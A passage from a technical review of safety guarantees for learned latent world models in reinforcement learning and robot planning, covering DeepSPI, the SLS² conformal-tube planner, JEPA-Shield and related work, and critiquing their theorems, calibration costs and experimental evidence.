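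Delgrange and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for losses estimated from samples, again with a discrete latent space. Limiting the sampling error to 10 with 95% confidence in this example would take about 21 trillion transitions, according to the formula in their proof.

### Results from pixels

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to push importance ratios beyond a chosen range. Because the policy acts on the latent state, updating the encoder can also change the policy. DeepSPI therefore puts the prediction losses inside PPO's clipped objective, so that they also give no incentive to push the ratios outside that range. The policy learns from real steps rather than imagined rollouts, so the world model mainly shapes the latent state.

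A small maze tests whether this prevents harmful merging. The agent sees 84-by-84-pixel images. It enters an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one otherwise. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns a small reward. Moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor but brings a much larger penalty in the lower one.

PPO merged the two end cells and always moved right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI represented the cells separately and moved up only in the upper corridor, for a return of about 8. These returns are medians over ten runs, with the clipping range set to respect the $1/\gamma$ limit. Moving up in both corridors would have given a return of −1.1.

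The maze is good evidence that prediction losses can preserve a distinction that PPO loses. An accompanying theorem implies that states close together in latent space probably have similar returns. This probability is taken over the states that the old policy visits, so rare states may be exceptions. Two situations with equal returns but different risks of a crash could still share a latent state.

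On 57 Atari games, with four consecutive frames as input, DeepSPI matched or exceeded PPO on the aggregate scores. It also did at least as well as a version that adds the same losses outside the clipped objective, and its transition loss was lower by 0.14 on average. However, the settings do not satisfy the theorem, which requires a ratio below 1.0101 at the discount used, 0.99. The clipping range extends to 1.1, and a ratio that high would require a discount below 0.91. Clipping also only discourages larger ratios without preventing them.

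Delgrange and colleagues write that the Atari results preserve "SPI-style properties", but they report no value of $\zeta$ for the games or the maze. They measured returns and prediction losses, not violations of a safety specification, so the experiments can't show whether model error causes unsafe behaviour.

A variant called DreamSPI does train its policy on imagined eight-step rollouts, which is closer to the use the improvement theorem describes. It made progress in several games, but its median score over all games was lower than the other methods' medians. Its latent state has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, as in some versions of Dreamer, which gives about $10^{48}$ latent states, far more than the 65,536 that the 2021 method used to keep model checking feasible.

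## Pixels to Proofs: probabilistic safety from calibrated latent errors

The bounds of Delgrange and colleagues require a far more accurate latent model than any they trained. An alternative is to measure how large the model's errors usually are, then plan a path that stays safe under any error of that size. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a planner called SLS² (Safe Latent Space System Level Synthesis), and proves a theorem about how often the latent state stays near the planned path.

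### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

The latent model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) without a decoder, the kind Toso and colleagues studied. An encoder turns each image into a short vector $z_t$, its embedding, and a second network learns to predict the embedding of the next image. An extra loss called SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, which keeps them from all becoming identical.

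A single image doesn't show motion, so the latent state also contains the latest change, $s_t = [z_t,\; z_t - z_{t-1}]$. It has 10 or 24 numbers in the tasks with safety constraints. A small network $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action $u_t$. Training runs $f$ for five steps on its own predictions and penalizes the error at each step. On a simulated two-joint arm with no safety constraint, the planner reached 83.5% of its goals with this five-step training, but only 24.5% with single-step training.

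### What the planner calibrates

Nath and colleagues calibrate three sets with split conformal prediction. The most important one contains the prediction errors that a plan has to withstand. For each calibration transition, they compute the error $e_i$, which is the encoded next state minus the predicted one. They also estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how large errors tend to be in each direction. Each error gets the score $e_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} e_i$, and conformal prediction turns the scores into a threshold $q$. The allowed errors then form an ellipsoid:

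$$\mathcal E(s,u) = \{\, e : e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e \le q \,\}.$$

Suppose uncorrelated errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one latent coordinate and 0.1 in another. With $q = 9$, the ellipsoid reaches 0.03 in the first direction and 0.3 in the second. A ball that covered the same errors would have to reach 0.3 in both directions, ten times farther than the ellipsoid does in the first.

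The second set contains the embeddings that count as failures. A classifier $c(z)$ learns from simulator labels to give positive scores to safe images and negative scores to violations. Calibration on held-out images of violations sets a threshold $\eta$ so that a new violation of the same kind scores at most $\eta$ with a chosen probability. The planner treats a latent state as safe only if its score is at least $\eta$.

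The third is an in-domain region, an ellipsoid sized to contain 90% of the calibration states. Plans must stay inside it, and so must every deviation that the allowed errors can cause.

### A tube around the plan

System level synthesis (SLS) is a method from control theory that plans a path and the corrections to it at the same time. Suppose the latent state is a single number, an action adds to it, and each prediction may be off by up to 0.1. If the robot executes ten planned actions without correcting for errors, the errors can add up to 1.0. If it corrects half of the current deviation at every step, the deviation stays below $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots = 0.2$. To keep the state below 3, the plan then only has to stay below 2.8.

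In general, the deviation from the planned state $\zeta_k$ is

$$s_k - \zeta_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \Phi_{k,j}\, w_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the error at step $j$, rescaled so that every allowed error has length at most 1. The matrix $\Phi_{k,j}$ describes how much of that error is left at step $k$ after the corrections. In the example, these matrices are the numbers 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. All the states that the sum can produce form the tube at step $k$. The planner chooses the path and the matrices together, subject to

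$$c(\zeta_k) \;\ge\; \eta + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big\lVert \nabla c(\zeta_k)\, \Phi_{k,j} \big\rVert .$$

The sum is the largest drop in the classifier's score that the allowed errors could cause, if the score changes linearly across the tube. The robot executes the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

### The theorem and its calibration cost

Let $\delta$ be the permitted failure probability for a plan of $T$ steps, and set $q$ so that each step has a failure probability of at most $\delta/T$. The theorem has three premises:

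1. At every step, the score of the real prediction error is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
2. The ellipsoid of allowed errors at the state the robot actually reaches lies inside the one the planner used.
3. The corrections keep a linearised version of the model inside the tube for every allowed error.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent state and the actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan. By the first premise, the chance that any of the $T$ errors falls outside its ellipsoid is at most $T \cdot \delta/T = \delta$. If none does, then by the second premise the planner allowed for every error, and by the third the state is supposed to stay in its tube.

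Splitting the failure probability over the steps means calibration needs more data. If a 20-step plan is allowed a 5% total failure probability, each step gets 0.25%. The threshold is the score at position $\lceil 0.9975\,(n+1) \rceil$ among $n$ sorted scores, which exists only if $n \ge 399$. With fewer transitions, the threshold is infinite and no plan can pass. With exactly 399, it equals the worst score in the data, so one bad transition sets the width of the tube. A 100-step plan with a 1% total would need at least 9,999 transitions.

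The experiments had enough data for this, with 40,000 to 100,000 calibration transitions for each of the three tasks. But they allowed high failure probabilities of 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope. If these probabilities apply to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees at least 60% containment for Rope, over only ten steps. If they apply to each step, the bound guarantees nothing for Rope or Cube.

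Replanning weakens the guarantee further. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026), an earlier paper on the same kind of planner, shows that the failure probabilities of the first steps of successive plans add up. If the percentages are read as totals, Rope has a 4% failure probability per step, so the sum reaches 100% after 25 replans. The recorded Rope episodes last about 80 steps on average.

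### Exchangeability when the planner chooses the actions

The calibration transitions come from expert rollouts that did not have to respect the safety constraint. In the Cube task, a robot arm must move a cube to a target while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. Nath and colleagues observe that the arm tends to lift the cube because of how the model was trained, and without the constraint their planner broke the limit in every trial. SLS² has to carry the cube low, which the expert presumably did less often. Enforcing the constraint therefore changes the distribution of transitions on which the guarantee depends.

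Searching for good plans creates another problem, even if the robot stays in familiar conditions. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a similar latent model for parking and samples up to 640 candidate plans per round. If 5% of plans have real errors larger than the error bound, a round of 640 contains about 32 of them. The planner may favour those plans, because underestimating the error can make a risky shortcut look safe. The paper states that its guarantee applies to the selected plan only if that plan is also exchangeable with the calibration data, which consist of recorded expert actions.

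The in-domain region in SLS² reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it. The region restricts states but not actions, so an unusually fast movement from a familiar position is still allowed. The planner can also spend most of its time in a part of the region with very few calibration transitions.

The calibration data have two further problems. First, successive transitions from one rollout are not independent, which also weakened Delgrange and colleagues' estimates. Second, the main text describes the data as held out, but the appendix says they come from the same expert rollouts used to train the models. If the prediction network was trained on those transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the ellipsoids would be too small.

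Statisticians can correct for a known change in distribution by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities needed for this are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the weights by limiting the change itself. In its main example, a pedestrian reacts to a self-driving car, so every new driving plan changes the pedestrian's behaviour. The method recalibrates after each update and adds a margin for how far the next update can shift the pedestrian's path. If the data support a safety radius of 1.5 metres and the update can shift the path by at most 0.2 metres, the new radius is 1.7 metres. The method requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian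 reacts to changes in the car's plan, and a planner that changes its plans in small steps.

### A reply for unfamiliar regions

Srinivasan and colleagues address distribution shift most directly, and two of them are also authors of SLS². Their robots know their physical state, so there is no encoder, but the tubes work in the same way. A calibration transition at distance $d$ from the planned state and action gets a weight proportional to $\rho^d$, with $\rho$ at most 1. The probability that the error leaves its ellipsoid at one step is then at most

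$$\alpha_k + 2\epsilon \bar d + 2\hat\epsilon M .$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the chosen failure probability, $\bar d$ is the weighted average distance to the calibration data, and $M$ is the longest axis of the tube. The constants $\epsilon$ and $\hat\epsilon$ limit how quickly the distribution of errors changes with distance. Pixels to Proofs sets $\alpha_k$ to 0.1/15 in its experiments, which totals 10% over 15 steps. If both constants were 0.1 and both distances were 0.05, each extra term would add 1% per step, and the total over 15 steps would rise from 10% to 40%.

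This bound is more realistic than one that assumes exchangeability, but nobody knows $\epsilon$ for a real robot. A smaller $\rho$ relies more on closer data, which reduces $\bar d$, but it can leave the data with too little total weight to give a finite threshold.

In one experiment, a simulated car started and finished outside the region covered by its training data, where an unmodelled force turned it towards an obstacle. Prediction errors initially fell outside the ellipsoids, so the bound failed when the car first met the new dynamics. The errors moved back inside as the car added its own observations to the calibration set, and the car still reached its goal reliably. Starting with fewer calibration points worked better because the tubes were wider and adapted sooner. With $\rho = 0.97$, a point ten units away still has 74% of the weight of a point at the same spot, so a large old dataset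 can easily outweigh a few new observations.

In another test, the car had to cross an unfamiliar zone to reach its goal. The planner with ellipsoids succeeded in all ten runs, a version with a fixed ball in nine, and one without error margins in eight. For a simulated quadcopter, the planner with ellipsoids completed eight of ten flights, and the one without error margins completed four.

SLS² builds on this work but goes back to equal weights. Its theorem assumes exchangeability instead of including terms for distribution shift.

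### Planned states, real states and curvature

The second premise is about where the planner evaluates its ellipsoids. It has to use the planned states, because the states the robot will reach aren't known in advance. For Cube and Rope, the premise holds automatically, since Nath and colleagues use one fixed covariance matrix for each task and the ellipsoid is therefore the same everywhere. For Reacher, a network predicts a different covariance for each state and action, so the ellipsoid at the real state can be larger than the one in the plan. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen. Srinivasan and colleagues' term $2\hat\epsilon M$ accounts for the same mismatch.

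Linearisation is a more serious gap. The planner approximates the model near the planned path with a linear one, which makes the matrices $\Phi_{k,j}$ easy to compute. But the model is a neural network and is nonlinear. The appendix proof shows that the real errors are among those the planner allowed for, then concludes that the real latent state stays in the tube. That step is valid only if the model is linear across the tube.

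A small example shows that the theorem can fail as stated. Let the latent state be one number, let the model be $f(s,u) = s + u + s^2$, and let every real prediction error be exactly 0.1. The plan is to stay at zero, and the correction cancels the whole deviation at each step. In the linearised model, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, so the tube has a half-width of 0.1. In reality, the state is 0.1 after one step. After two steps it is

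$$0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1^2 + 0.1 = 0.11 ,$$

which is outside the tube. All three premises hold, including exchangeability, because all the scores are equal. Yet the state leaves the tube every time.

*Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) bounds the missing term, the linearisation error, by a constant for the model's worst curvature times the square of the largest deviation. The method adds this bound to the other disturbances and optimises it together with the path. In the example, the constant is 1, so the half-width $r$ must satisfy $r = 0.1 + r^2$, which gives about 0.113. If the prediction error were above 0.25 instead of 0.1, this equation would have no solution, and the corrected tube would keep getting wider.

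The repair is therefore minor when errors are small, but it requires a curvature limit for the latent model. Leeman and colleagues suggest finding this limit by sampling or with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed ranges for a function's output. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the linearisation error out of their implementation because it is small in practice. SLS² includes no term for this error in either its theorem or its planner.

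The classifier constraint also uses a linear approximation. This is exact for Cube, whose classifier is linear in the embedding, but not for Reacher and Rope. The planner takes only one optimisation step before each action instead of iterating until the solution converges. The constraints may therefore hold only approximately, whereas the theorem assumes a controller that satisfies its conditions fully.

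### From latent containment to physical safety

Even a repaired theorem would show only that the latent state is in its tube. The proof doesn't involve the failure classifier, but physical safety also requires the classifier to give a score below $\eta$ to every violation that the robot could reach inside the tube.

The calibration guarantee covers violations drawn in the same way as the calibration images. The planner reaches different ones because it avoids everything the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier for Cube misses only violations with gripper heights between 9.0 and 9.2 centimetres. If the violating calibration images are spread evenly over heights from 9 to 30 centimetres, about 1% of them fall in that band, so the classifier passes a test that requires it to catch 99% of violations. A planner that carries the cube as high as it can without being flagged could still enter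 that band repeatedly.

The three constraints, on an arm's joint angle, a gripper's height and a rope's position relative to a fixed obstacle, are also fairly easy for a latent state to represent. A model that predicts how the arm or rope moves is likely to encode them. The block that was missing from the latent state in Mootz and colleagues' maze would be a harder test.

JEPA-Shield moves the safety check out of latent space. One network translates each imagined rollout into the vehicle's position and heading, and another marks unsafe areas in the current image. Calibration uses one score per trajectory, the largest scaled error over all steps and coordinates, so the failure probability doesn't have to be divided among steps. A 5% limit on that probability requires at least 19 calibration trajectories, whatever their length, and the experiments used 1,000. The guarantee is about the vehicle's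 physical location, which can be measured directly. It doesn't cover mistakes in the map of unsafe areas, and it applies to a plan executed without replanning.

The parking planner had no violations in 288 simulated trials with frequent replanning. Without the shield, 34.4% of trials were unsafe in the hardest setting, a tractor with a trailer. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues also combine system level synthesis with camera images. They use a learned map from visual features to a low-dimensional observation, with error bounds that depend on the state.

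### Safety with and without the tube

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation on about 35 start-goal pairs per task. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must keep its second joint out of a range of angles. In Rope, two arms carry a rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
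| Without tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| Without tubes or in-domain region | 100% | 25.00% | 77.78% |
| Latent safety filter, their version | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |
| Latent policy barrier | 0% | 0% | 57.15% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |

The latent policy barrier penalises plans that move away from safe training states. On Cube and Rope, SLS² reached the goal without a violation more often than the other methods, in 94.29% and 88.57% of trials respectively.

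Removing the tubes is the most informative comparison, because the world model, the classifier and its threshold stay the same. On Cube, safety fell from 94% to 31%. Plans that barely satisfied the constraint in the model often violated it in the simulator, and a margin prevented most of these violations. This is good evidence that errors in the model or the classifier caused them, though the unfinished optimisation could have contributed. The comparison doesn't show that calibration found the right margin. A planner that aimed for 8 centimetres instead of 9 might have done as well, and the experiment has no such baseline. Reacher doesn't test the tubes, because the planners without them were also always safe. The in-domain region made no clear difference on any task.

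The latent safety filter did surprisingly badly. On Rope it was no safer than having no constraint, and on Cube it failed every time. Nath and colleagues report that its value function did not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones on Rope. Nakamura and colleagues' own filter did much better on other tasks, so the failure may come from how this version was trained. This version also intervened only when the predicted value fell to zero, whereas Nakamura and colleagues kept a safety margin. On Cube, a filter can only override a planner that keeps proposing to lift the cube, while SLS² searches for a low path from the start.

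With 35 safe trials out of 35, the violation rate could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. For Cube, which had two violations, the limit is about 17%. The trials also don't test the theorem directly, because the paper doesn't report how often the encoded latent state left its tube. It only shows example rollouts that stayed inside. Every Rope trial was safe even though the guarantee was at most 60%, which suggests that the tubes were wide enough for reasons the theorem doesn't capture.

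In the real-robot experiment, the planner used two arms to bring a rope to the goal shown in an image. But it ran without tubes or safety constraints, so the experiment provides no evidence about safety. Speed is one obstacle to a full test, because a real rope, unlike a simulated one, keeps swinging while the planner computes. SLS² took 0.65 seconds per step on Rope, while the simulated data have 20 steps per second.
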